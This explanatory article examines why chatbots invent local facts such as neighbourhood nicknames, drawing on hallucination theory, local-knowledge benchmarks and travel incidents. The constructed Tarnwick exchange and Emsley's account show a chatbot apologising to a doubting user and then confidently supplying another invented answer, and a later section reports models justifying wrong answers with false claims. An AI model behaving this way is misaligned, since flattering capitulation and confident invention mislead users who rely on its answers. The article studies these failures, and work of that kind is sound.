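# Why chatbots invent answers about obscure local facts, and how users can catch them

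## What happens when a chatbot is asked for a neighbourhood's nickname

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are usually right about well-documented facts, such as the capital of Peru. When asked about something few people ever wrote down, such as what residents call one part of a small town, a chatbot may give a name that no resident has ever used, along with a made-up story about it. Such an answer is a fabrication, meaning a specific, plausible claim that the chatbot produces without a source. There appears to be no study of fabricated neighbourhood nicknames, but researchers have tested chatbots on rare facts, local facts and things that do not exist. Any account of the nickname case has to draw on those tests.

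This constructed example shows how a chatbot can invent a nickname, then invent another when the user doubts the first. Lower Quarry is a district of the fictional town of Tarnwick, where nobody calls it the Kilns or the Dip. A user asks, "What do locals call Lower Quarry in Tarnwick?" The chatbot replies, "Locals call it the Kilns, after the old brickworks that once stood there." The user writes back, "Are you sure? I have never heard anyone say that." The chatbot answers, "You're right, and I apologise for the mistake. Locals actually call Lower Quarry the Dip."

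Emsley (2023) describes a real exchange of this kind in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in a schizophrenia journal. He asked the chatbot for literature on the thalamus and antipsychotic treatment, and it gave him five references, three of which he could not find anywhere. When he told it to check a wrong reference, it apologised and gave a "correct" one that was also wrong, and its third attempt was no better.

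### Where the answer comes from

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model ranks the tokens that could follow the user's question, and the chatbot picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* stresses that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true. That is a fair description, but it leaves open how much the model learned about the world beforehand.

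Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. Most of its information about Tarnwick comes from this stage, if anyone has written about it. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. A well-trained assistant would sometimes abstain, meaning it would reply "I don't know" or decline to answer, and that would have been the right response for Lower Quarry.

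A closed-book answer relies on the model's training alone. Many chatbots can also give search-assisted answers, for which the system fetches web pages and gives them to the model before it writes. A search-assisted answer can be wrong because the system found a bad page or the model misread a good one. The two Tarnwick answers are closed-book, so neither of these errors applies to them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real test from May 2025, in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and answered without searching the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong.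 An error rate can't be estimated from one question put to three models that newer ones have since replaced. But like "the Kilns, after the old brickworks", each answer was specific and plausible.

### The word for it

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that researchers borrowed "hallucination" from psychology because the false text resembles an unreal perception that feels real. Critics reply that a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. The philosophers in Scientific American prefer "bullshit", meaning talk that is indifferent to truth. "Fabrication" suits the nickname case better because it refers only to the made-up claim and needs no theory of perception, memory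 or attitude.

The word "fabrication" has the drawback of suggesting intent to deceive, which a model doesn't need in order to produce a false nickname. In research ethics the word means misconduct, and Emsley chose it partly for that association. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop all three metaphors and ask what anyone would lose by writing "factually incorrect" or "wrong". For Lower Quarry, those terms would miss the fact that the nickname never had a source, whereas an out-of-date bus timetable is also wrong but once had one.

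The dispute over terms complicates the evidence, because researchers who use the same term often measure different things. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, by Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, reviewed 103 publications and found no agreement on what "hallucination" means. "Confabulation" is also used inconsistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details. In its example, a model given identical instructions names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), would call this a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the correct answer. It reserves "confabulation" for confident errors that rewording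 the question doesn't fix.

Kim and colleagues also exclude any reply that admits doubt. On their definition "I'm not certain, but some people may say the Kilns" is no hallucination at all, since it warns the reader to check. Only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so a published hallucination rate may or may not count hedged answers. (They also cite a survey of researchers in which about 40% preferred the word "fabrication".)

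### Three false answers that look alike

"The Kilns, after the old brickworks" makes three claims at once: that people use the name, that they use it for Lower Quarry, and that it comes from a brickworks. Any of the three can fail. Still within the constructed example, the town could differ in these ways:

- Nobody in Tarnwick has ever said "the Kilns" of anywhere. This is the situation in the exchange above, a nickname that no one uses.
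- Tarnwick people do say "the Kilns", but they mean the streets behind the railway station. The chatbot has attached a real nickname to the wrong place.
- Residents do call Lower Quarry the Kilns, after a pub that closed long ago, and the district never had a brickworks. The nickname is real and the origin story is false.

The user sees the same sentence in each case, but checking it produces different results. If nobody uses the nickname, residents won't recognise it, which at least warns the user. If the nickname belongs to somewhere else, a web search may bring up genuine mentions of the Kilns in Tarnwick, and a hurried reader will take them for confirmation. A false origin story is probably the hardest to catch. A resident who is asked "Do you call it the Kilns?" will say yes, and the user will then take the brickworks story as confirmed too, although nobody asked about it.

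A false origin story may also come from a human source. People often tell false stories about real place names, and some of those stories get into print. If a local website once credited the name to a brickworks, a chatbot that repeats the story is passing on somebody's mistake. The misplaced nickname can arise in the same way, from a page whose author mixed up two districts. The model made the connection up only if no such text exists. A user cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

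### Why local nicknames are a hard case

Emsley could look for his missing references in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and Kalai knew the title of his own dissertation. There is no comparable record for vernacular place names, the names residents use. Official registers may not contain them, and people often say them far more than they write them. A language model therefore has little text to learn from, and a web search is a weak check because a real nickname can be as absent from the web as an invented one.

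Residents also disagree. Older people may use one name and newcomers another, while people on the disputed edge of the district insist that they live somewhere else. Some districts have no nickname, but the question "What do locals call Lower Quarry?" presupposes that there is one and that locals share it. Disagreement among residents also makes a false answer harder to disprove. A resident who has never heard of the Kilns cannot rule out that people on the next street use the name, whereas anyone can check a dissertation by looking at its title page.

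An outsider can judge the answer only by how plausible it sounds. A district with "Quarry" in its name might well have had clay, bricks and kilns, so the answer sounds right. But real nicknames often come from a joke, a vanished shop or a mispronunciation, and can sound less likely to a stranger than the invented one. The outsider may therefore reject the real nickname in favour of the invention.

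The closest research parallel is *FFE-Hallu* (2026), which tests whether language models produce or endorse Persian idioms and proverbs that do not exist. The paper assumes, but does not measure, that external fact checking cannot reliably catch such errors and that spotting them takes cultural and linguistic knowledge. Extending this to nicknames is an inference. Nicknames may be even harder to check, because only the residents of a few streets can confirm what people call Lower Quarry, whereas a proverb is known across a whole language community.

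### The "Sacred Canyon of Humantay"

A wrong nickname mostly just embarrasses its user, but an invented destination can put people in danger. In September 2025 the BBC reported on two tourists in Peru who were setting out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a place that does not exist. Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*, an account of the BBC report, says that Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a local guide, overheard the pair and became alarmed. They then showed him a screenshot. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* quotes him telling the BBC that the text was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", and that the name combined two places that had nothing to do with the description. The tourists had already spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road, with no guide and no actual destination.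 Gongora Meza warned that at 4,000 metres, people who follow such advice can find themselves without oxygen or a phone signal.

The identity of the program that produced the canyon is much less certain than some retellings suggest. The guide names no product in the remarks about the screenshot that ZME Science quotes. Futurism's quotation from him includes "ChatGPT", but in square brackets, which mark an editor's addition, and only as an example of the kind of program he meant. Mugglehead's *Getting AI bots to plan your next trip could be dangerous* calls the chatbot unspecified, but Which?'s *AI can help plan a cheaper holiday* states that ChatGPT had described the canyon in detail. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Měl to být tajný ráj na zemi* ("It was supposed to be a secret paradise on earth") also names ChatGPT, says the tourists were English and dates the episode to October, which is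 apparently after the BBC had reported it. An entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, refers to "AI tools like ChatGPT" in a summary labelled "AI generated".

The reports establish that a named guide saw a screenshot describing a canyon he knew did not exist, but the tool remains unidentified. Neither ZME Science nor Futurism reports whether it had searched the web, so nobody can safely cite the canyon as something a chatbot invented without searching. The tool could have found two real pages and combined them.

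In Tasmania, an invented place reached the public through a blog post rather than a chat. CNN's *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* reports that a tour company's AI-generated post recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a tranquil favourite among hikers. Weldborough is a real town, but the springs do not exist. The company's owner said he had outsourced the marketing and was abroad when the post went up. Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, told CNN that she was getting about five calls a day about the springs and that at least two or three people a day were coming to the hotel to look for them. She said the local river is freezing, but a stranger would not know that. Until the company deleted the post, a traveller who looked up the springs could have found a tour operator's page recommending them.

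## How little a model learns about small places

A language model can learn what people call a district only if somebody has written the name down, and for a small district perhaps nobody has.

### Names missing from the registers

A gazetteer is a register that gives each place's name, type and location. Mapping agencies such as Britain's Ordnance Survey produce gazetteers, and volunteers add to open ones such as OpenStreetMap. *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) explains that the compilers of early digital gazetteers took names from maps, older gazetteers and the records of naming authorities. Names that existed only in speech were therefore left out. *Geospatial Semantics* (2017) notes that official gazetteers often lack the names people use in everyday conversation. According to *A natural language processing and geospatial clustering framework* (2018), some gazetteers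 aim to cover a large area. Their compilers have little reason to find out which names the residents of a few streets use.

Wijegunarathna and colleagues separate vernacular names, which people commonly use whether or not they are official, from nicknames that mostly decorate a description. "Brum" is a vernacular name for Birmingham, while "the City of Light" is a nickname for Paris. Everyday English would call both nicknames, but a user who asks what locals call Lower Quarry wants a name like "Brum". We can't infer much from these examples about what a model could have learned about Tarnwick, since huge numbers of people have written about Birmingham and Paris.

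Researchers have tried to fill the gaps by collecting names from casual writing, such as classified advertisements, phone listings and photo tags. One early method searched web pages for addresses and for prepositions that often precede place names, then checked the candidate names with a web search. On the advertising site GumTree, it found about 20 names in and around Cardiff that were missing from an Ordnance Survey gazetteer. The 2018 framework similarly collects names from housing advertisements, and uses the advertisements' map coordinates to estimate roughly where each name applies.

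So some unofficial names do appear in writing, and a language model may have read the same advertisements. But these methods can find only names that somebody typed, and a landlord will probably choose a name that attracts tenants over one that the neighbours find funny. Another project avoided the problem by asking people to label an online map with the names they used, but its coverage depended on how many people took part.

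### Facts that occur only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) bases a statistical argument on this kind of scarcity. A model can work out some facts it has never read. For example, it can use the rules of arithmetic to tell that 120,523 is larger than 572, even if no page has ever compared them. The paper calls a fact "arbitrary" if nobody could determine it from the rest of the training data. Most nicknames are arbitrary in this sense. People might call a district named Lower Quarry the Kilns or the Dip, and no rule would let a model work out which.

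For arbitrary facts, a model's errors depend on how many of the facts never appeared in its training data. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the share of observations that occurred exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

A constructed example shows why this works. A collection has 1,000 notes, each giving the nickname of one district, and 400 of them are singletons, meaning that no other note concerns the same district. If we pull out one note at random, there is a 40% chance that it is a singleton, and only then is its district missing from the other 999. The next note from the same source should therefore also concern an unseen district about 40% of the time.

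A model can make false statements about facts it has never seen because of how it learns to predict text. A base model, meaning a model after pretraining and before post-training, has learned to predict text like its training data. To predict well, it must give some probability to facts that were not in that data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", even if its training data never mentioned this lunch. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, because there are far more plausible lunches than real ones. Similarly, a base model trained on many sentences of the form "locals call it the..." will give some probability to new ones. When it has to finish one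 about an unfamiliar district, it has many plausible names to choose from and no information about which is right.

### The theorem

The 2024 paper deals with text that a model writes without any question, and it leaves out the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues later added both. In their setting, each question has a set of possible answers, of which one is correct. The correct answer is random and independent of the answers to all other questions, so there is no pattern to learn. The training data contain correct answers and some "I don't know" replies, but no false statements. Whatever algorithm developers use to train the model, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

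$$E \geq s - \frac{2}{W} - L - m, \qquad \text{where } L = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the share of the base model's replies that are wrong, when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data.
- N is the number of training examples, each of which pairs a question with a reply.
- s is the singleton rate. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring "I don't know" replies, divided by N.
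- W is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, counted for whichever question has the fewest. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so for birthdays the term 2/W takes off only about half a percentage point.
- L allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training data. It shrinks as N grows. In its formula, ln N is the natural logarithm of N.
- m measures miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W. The model produces answers from this group with a certain frequency, and they have a certain frequency in the language it is learning from. The difference between the two is m.

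This requirement is weaker than ordinary calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps m small. If the model produced the high-probability answers too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of half valid replies and half random errors, and uses its probabilities to sort them. The paper proves that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, apart from the small corrections. When the model has never read an arbitrary fact, sorting is no better than tossing a coin and goes wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate means that a calibrated base model answering such questions is wrong almost every time.

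In the example of the notes, 400 of 1,000 training examples are singletons, so s is 0.4. In a very large collection with the same proportion of singletons, where the other terms are negligible, a calibrated base model gives a wrong answer to roughly 40% or more of nickname questions. With only 1,000 examples, the allowance for luck is about 2.4, which is larger than any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. At a million examples, the allowance falls to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum is about 28%. At a hundred million, it is above 38%.

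The same theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a minimum much higher than 40% in this example. A poorly trained model can still do worse.

The 400 singletons indicate how many other districts have nicknames that never appear in the training data. The model's errors fall on those districts, not on the singletons, all of which it may have memorised.

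### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate for nicknames, so 40% is only an illustration. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to doubt that facts that occur once are rare, even in a body of text as large as the web. Developers deliberately remove duplicate pages, and in many kinds of data the share of items that occur once stays about the same as the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala mention the notes of public meetings as a likely source of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. If Tarnwick's nicknames are written down at all, they are probably somewhere like that.

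The argument doesn't explain every fabrication. A published article usually appears on its author's website, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. According to Kalai and Vempala, models therefore aren't statistically bound to invent references. The false references that ChatGPT gave Emsley must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store every title along with everything else. Invented nicknames for famous districts must also have another cause, because thousands of pages repeat the real ones.

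Real nicknames also don't fully fit the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, but residents may use several names for Lower Quarry, or none. It also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, though local websites contain plenty, and that people ask about places in the same proportions as the training data discuss them. A user who asks about an obscure part of a small town is asking about a place the training data rarely mention. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where the last two assumptions fail.

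The most important limit is that the bound applies to base models. People use chatbots that have been through post-training, which can make a model less calibrated but also less prone to error. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated after it. However, the test was multiple choice, so the model didn't have to write its own answers.

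A model can also escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, and blame its persistence largely on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Whether today's chatbots abstain when asked about a small place has to be tested.

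### Questions about American counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested language models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. A county is much larger than a neighbourhood, but many of the questions are about small matters. Of the total, 6,120 came from census and similar statistics, 4,662 from local news and 4,000 from local Reddit forums. A language model wrote each news and forum question from a particular article or discussion, and another model kept only those with a single factual answer.

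Two of the 13 models in the paper are repeats of other entries with web search switched on. The closed-book results for the other 11 are below. A reply counts as an answer unless it was empty or amounted to "I don't know".

| Model | Non-numerical: correct | Non-numerical: answered | Numerical: correct | Numerical: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100.0% | 12.8% | 100.0% |
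| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100.0% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | 100.0% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 100.0% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 99.6% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 99.7% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7% | 99.7% | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5% | 99.6% | 4.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 27.3% | 99.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
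| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 99.6% | 3.1% | 75.2% |

The nickname question, "What do locals call Lower Quarry?", is non-numerical, and for questions like it the models' answer rates matter more than their scores. The researchers' instructions allowed the models to express uncertainty, yet no model declined more than 0.7% of the non-numerical questions. Qwen3-8B answered nearly all of them and was right on fewer than one in four. GPT-4o was able to abstain, and declined most of the numerical questions, but it answered 99.6% of the non-numerical ones and got two thirds of them wrong.

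A wrong answer in this test wasn't necessarily invented, since the model may have repeated an outdated figure or confused two counties. Numerical answers had to fall within 2% of the true value to count as correct, which is a hard standard to meet from memory. GPT-4o-mini marked the non-numerical answers, though it agreed with human markers on 96% of a sample of 200. Every question came from a source that contained the answer, so the test didn't cover questions with no correct answer, such as one about a nickname that doesn't exist. A model that always answers will get all of those questions wrong.

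### Cafés, streets and restaurants

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know about individual cafés and roads. Its test, GeoHaluBench, has 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city, built from two open map databases. One question asks which of these is a place in Beijing: "Silver Spoon Cafe", "Haidian Library" or "None of the other options". The library exists. A language model made up the café, and the researchers checked that it was not in their data. A model that chooses the café has accepted a fabrication, and one that chooses "None" has made what the researchers call an omission.

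The paper reports tests of 20 models. The best on Beijing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 50.3%, compared with 35.5% for random choice. Two models did worse than random choice overall, and 10 of the 19 models in the Beijing table did worse on the questions about whether a place exists. One of the smallest models tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, beat GPT-4o on those questions. The scores are so close to chance that the ranking of the models means little, but clearly none had learned much about the streets of Beijing.

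Wang and colleagues found more omission than fabrication, and concluded that the main problem is missing knowledge. The multiple-choice format probably contributes to this result, because a model that has encountered neither the library nor the café can sensibly choose "None". When a user asks a chatbot for a nickname, there is no such option, so the chatbot has to produce "I don't know of one" unprompted. The county results suggest that models seldom do this.

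Models fabricated much more in a test where they had to supply the names themselves. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models about restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. They sent nearly a million requests, varying the imaginary user's age, income, sex and residential status. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants that the models named matched no real local establishment in the researchers' database. Some of those may be real restaurants missing from the database, so the figure is only an estimate of fabrication. Across all the requests it received, a model failed to name an average of 94.2% of a neighbourhood's real restaurants.

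This appears to be the closest published result to the nickname case, and it includes recent models. The fabrication rate was 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, down from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, down from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models did better, but almost a quarter of the names were still unmatched. Restaurants are also an easier case than nicknames, because their owners want people to write about them.

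### Which places the models know

Chen and colleagues found more fabrication in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. In New York, the rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several neighbourhoods in the outer boroughs. After allowing for the other factors, neighbourhoods with higher incomes had slightly more fabrication. The researchers suggest that these areas may have small restaurants that residents know well but that leave little trace online. A nickname is a more extreme case, since a whole street may know it even if it has never been posted online.

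Models' knowledge also varies by country and continent. *ListQA* (2026) tested models' recall of lists of facts from Wikipedia and found the weakest results on Africa and Asia, in every model family and at every size. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, reports that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse with important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. It also reports that models often merge the histories of distinct indigenous peoples. A comparable error about a town would be giving one district's nickname to another.

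The pattern has exceptions. In *ListQA*, most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States, but that region supplied only a small share of the questions, so the result may be partly chance. Wang and colleagues give GeoHaluBench results on six cities for seven models. All seven did best on New York, which fits the idea that models learn more about much-discussed places. The researchers tested Cairo, Kabul and Sucre to support their claim that models do worse in less documented cities, but three of the seven models scored higher on Kabul and Sucre than on Beijing. One possible reason is that the language model that wrote the false options produced less convincing names for cities it had learned little about, which would make the questions easier.

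In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, including 220 on regional vocabulary and expressions. They tested 32 freely downloadable models and three leading commercial ones. Performance was uneven across regions, which they take as a sign of gaps in the training data.

Gao and colleagues had human reviewers recheck each question that fewer than 10% of the downloadable models answered correctly. Of 190 such questions, the reviewers threw out 41, usually because statistical sources disagreed or more than one answer was defensible. Sometimes, then, a model is marked wrong on a local question because the question is flawed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own answers may also be wrong, especially for places with little online activity.

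### Too little text, or the wrong design?

Gao and colleagues think these failures have a deeper cause than a shortage of training data about small places. They argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are poorly suited to local knowledge because they have no explicit mechanism for reasoning about space, time and culture. They see the failures as evidence of "fundamental architectural limitations rather than simple knowledge gaps". If they are right, training a model on more text about Tarnwick would not be enough to fix the problem.

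The researchers argue that larger models do no better. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model scored 22.9% on non-numerical questions, but the other four all scored between 27.3% and 28.0%, even though the largest has more than 16 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) as the 14B model. A difference of 0.7 points is better described as no change than as the decline the researchers report for the largest model. Scarce data would produce this result, because if the developer trained the whole family on much the same text, a larger model has more room to store facts but no extra facts to store.

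Closed-book scores on the non-numerical questions ranged from 22.9% to 52.5% across different developers' models. The researchers' criticism of transformers is meant to apply to all the models, so it can't explain why one got more than twice as many answers right as another. Differences in training data could explain the gap, but so could differences in post-training or in how much of the text each model retained.

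The version of GPT-4o in the test also predates some of the Reddit discussions. It dates from August 2024, while the discussions ran from January 2024 to March 2025. No change of architecture would have let it learn from discussions that had not yet taken place.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from the numerical questions. Many websites repeat a county's median household income, so a model's training data probably included the figure, or an earlier year's, more than once. But no model answered more than 12.8% of the numerical questions correctly without searching. Transformers may retain exact figures badly. However, the test also included obscure statistics, such as the share of a county's cropland that farmers fertilise, and the more natural explanation for errors on those is that the figures rarely appear online. Sorting the questions by how often each figure appears online would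 help to separate the two explanations.

A more direct test is to keep a model's design the same and change what it is trained on. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on true and false statements about places. Its score on a version of GeoHaluBench that also offered "Cannot Determine" as an answer rose from 35.1% to 48.6%. The gain looks like good evidence that the model had simply lacked information, and none of the training statements was identical to a test question. But the same language model had made up the false place names for both the training and the test, so Llama may partly have learned to recognise that model's style of invention.

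Chen and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants in the neighbourhood and told it to pick 10. Fabrication fell from 31.1% to 0.0%. This shows that a transformer can give correct local names when it is given them. It doesn't show that the models would have remembered the restaurants if they had read about them in training, because copying from a list is far easier than recalling names. Live web search, which is closer to what a user would have, lowered fabrication significantly in only two of the five cities.

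A lack of training data is enough to explain why models get local nicknames wrong. However well a model reasons about space, it could not recover an arbitrary name that appears nowhere in its training data. A different architecture might retain more from a single mention, which would help with a nickname that appears once in council meeting notes, but not with one that residents have only ever spoken aloud.

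## How a plausible name and story get written

A model can produce a nickname for Lower Quarry even if nobody has ever written one down. It needs only probabilities for the next word, which it can calculate for any text.

### One token at a time

The chatbot's software first splits the user's question into tokens. Common words such as "locals" usually stay whole, while an unfamiliar name such as "Tarnwick" will probably become fragments, perhaps "Tarn" and "wick". At each step in writing the answer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, then picks one token.

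*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the scores depend on the model's internal state, which depends on all the text so far. The next calculation uses both the user's question and the model's own earlier words as text to continue. If one of the model's words was a guess, nothing in the text marks it as one.

### A certainty and a guess

Suppose a model has to continue two unfinished sentences. The probabilities are made up, and each name counts as one token to keep the sums simple. After "New York is called the Big", the word "Apple" has a probability of 98% and two other words have 1% each. After "Locals call Lower Quarry the", "Kilns" has 12%, "Dip" has 9%, "Bottoms" has 8%, and 71 other names have 1% each.

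The software has to pick one word in both cases, so "New York is called the Big Apple" and "Locals call Lower Quarry the Kilns" look equally certain. The user doesn't see that the probability for Lower Quarry's nickname was spread across many names, and that "Kilns" came first with only 12%.

The 12% measures how well "Kilns" continues the text, not the chance that locals really say "the Kilns". In the constructed town, all 74 names are false. Once the reply reaches "Locals call Lower Quarry the", almost nothing but a name can follow. The model could have abstained more easily at the start, when "I don't know of one" was still a natural opening.

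### Temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sum covers every token the model could choose. Temperatures below 1 favour the leading tokens, and temperatures above 1 even out the differences. The formula doesn't work at 0, so there the software simply takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. For the constructed Lower Quarry sentence, the results are:

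| Temperature | "Kilns" | "Dip" | "Bottoms" | The other 71 names together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 22.5% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 88.4% |

"Apple" would still have an 83% probability at temperature 2, because it started so far ahead. At temperature 0, a user who asked about Lower Quarry ten times should get "the Kilns" ten times. The selection rule would produce that consistency even if the model had no evidence about Tarnwick.

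Changing the temperature can therefore change which invented name the user gets, but it cannot supply a real one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with questions about things that don't exist. It kept the temperature at 0, so random choice can't explain the models' answers. Ten of the models still described more than a tenth of the invented businesses, events and product brands as if they were real.

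### Where the reply takes its direction

Most words in a reply involve much less uncertainty than the name does. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measures this with entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In the paper's example, a reply from the model Qwen3.5-9B, entropy rises early, where the reply places the answer in Britain, and again at "Nicola", the word that selects the answer. The words in between follow almost automatically from grammar. This is only one example, but the Lower Quarry answer probably has a similar pattern, with high entropy at the name and low entropy at "call" and "the".

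*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) finds that true and false replies to the same prompt diverge at the first generated token. The researchers also copied internal values from one run of the model into another. This made a correct run false 87.5% of the time but corrected a false run only 33.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% to 12.5% in control tests. Correction worked better when they sustained it for longer.

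They conclude that the model had the relevant knowledge, since it sometimes answered the same prompt correctly. That can't be true of Lower Quarry, which has no real nickname. If the finding still applies, a chatbot that has already written "Locals call it" is unlikely to decline to give a name.

### Why the invention fits the place

The Lower Quarry distribution is flat only among suitable names. "Kilns" and "Dip" have similar probabilities, while "Thursday" has almost none. A model can learn from the names of real places which words are suitable. People call the area around Stoke-on-Trent the Potteries after its best-known industry. London's South Bank is named for its position on the river, and districts called Little Italy are named for migrants. A model that has read many such examples has learned how nicknames are formed and what usually explains them, but it has learned nothing about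 Tarnwick.

Words in the question then make some names more likely than others. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes many false answers to associations between sequences of words. In one of its examples, mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John". "Quarry" could similarly make "Kilns" more likely, since text about quarries often mentions clay, lime and bricks.

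Recombining parts of real names is enough to make a plausible new one. Jung and Gonen (2026) used this method in *PHANTOMBENCH* to produce 62,411 terms and names for things that don't exist. Their program blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then put it in place of "nuclear" to make "entermolecule chemistry". For historical events, it joined the common opening "Battle for" to "Wagner". The researchers kept only names that did not appear in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

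Two people rated samples of the names for plausibility on a five-point scale. Invented terms averaged 3.89 and rare real ones 3.50. For events, works and other named things, the invented examples averaged 3.71 and the real ones 4.29. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples were small, and the raters' agreement on the terms was barely better than chance. The invented events and works seemed less specific than real ones. Still, if a program that shuffles word parts can produce names that pass as real, it is not surprising that a language model can too.

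### The name commits the story

Once "the Kilns" is in the text, the model continues from it, and text about kilns often mentions bricks, pottery or lime. In the constructed example, "brickworks" might have a probability of 70% after "the Kilns, after the old". If the software had picked "the Dip" instead, the story would probably have been about a road that drops towards a river. The 70% therefore depends on "Kilns" having been picked first, which had a probability of only 12%. The chance of getting both words is 12% × 70%, or 8.4%.

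The order also affects how much an explanation counts as evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a user who tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model calculates its answer from a text that now includes the new question, so the answer is no evidence that the model had settled on a number earlier. The same applies if the user asks why people call Lower Quarry the Kilns. The brickworks may have influenced the choice of name, since "Quarry" could have made both "brickworks" and "Kilns" more probable, but an explanation written afterwards can't show that it did.

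#### The first "snowballing" experiments

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model may support a wrong answer with claims it would reject if asked about them separately. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time, so both usually gave an answer before any reasoning. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered that it is not.

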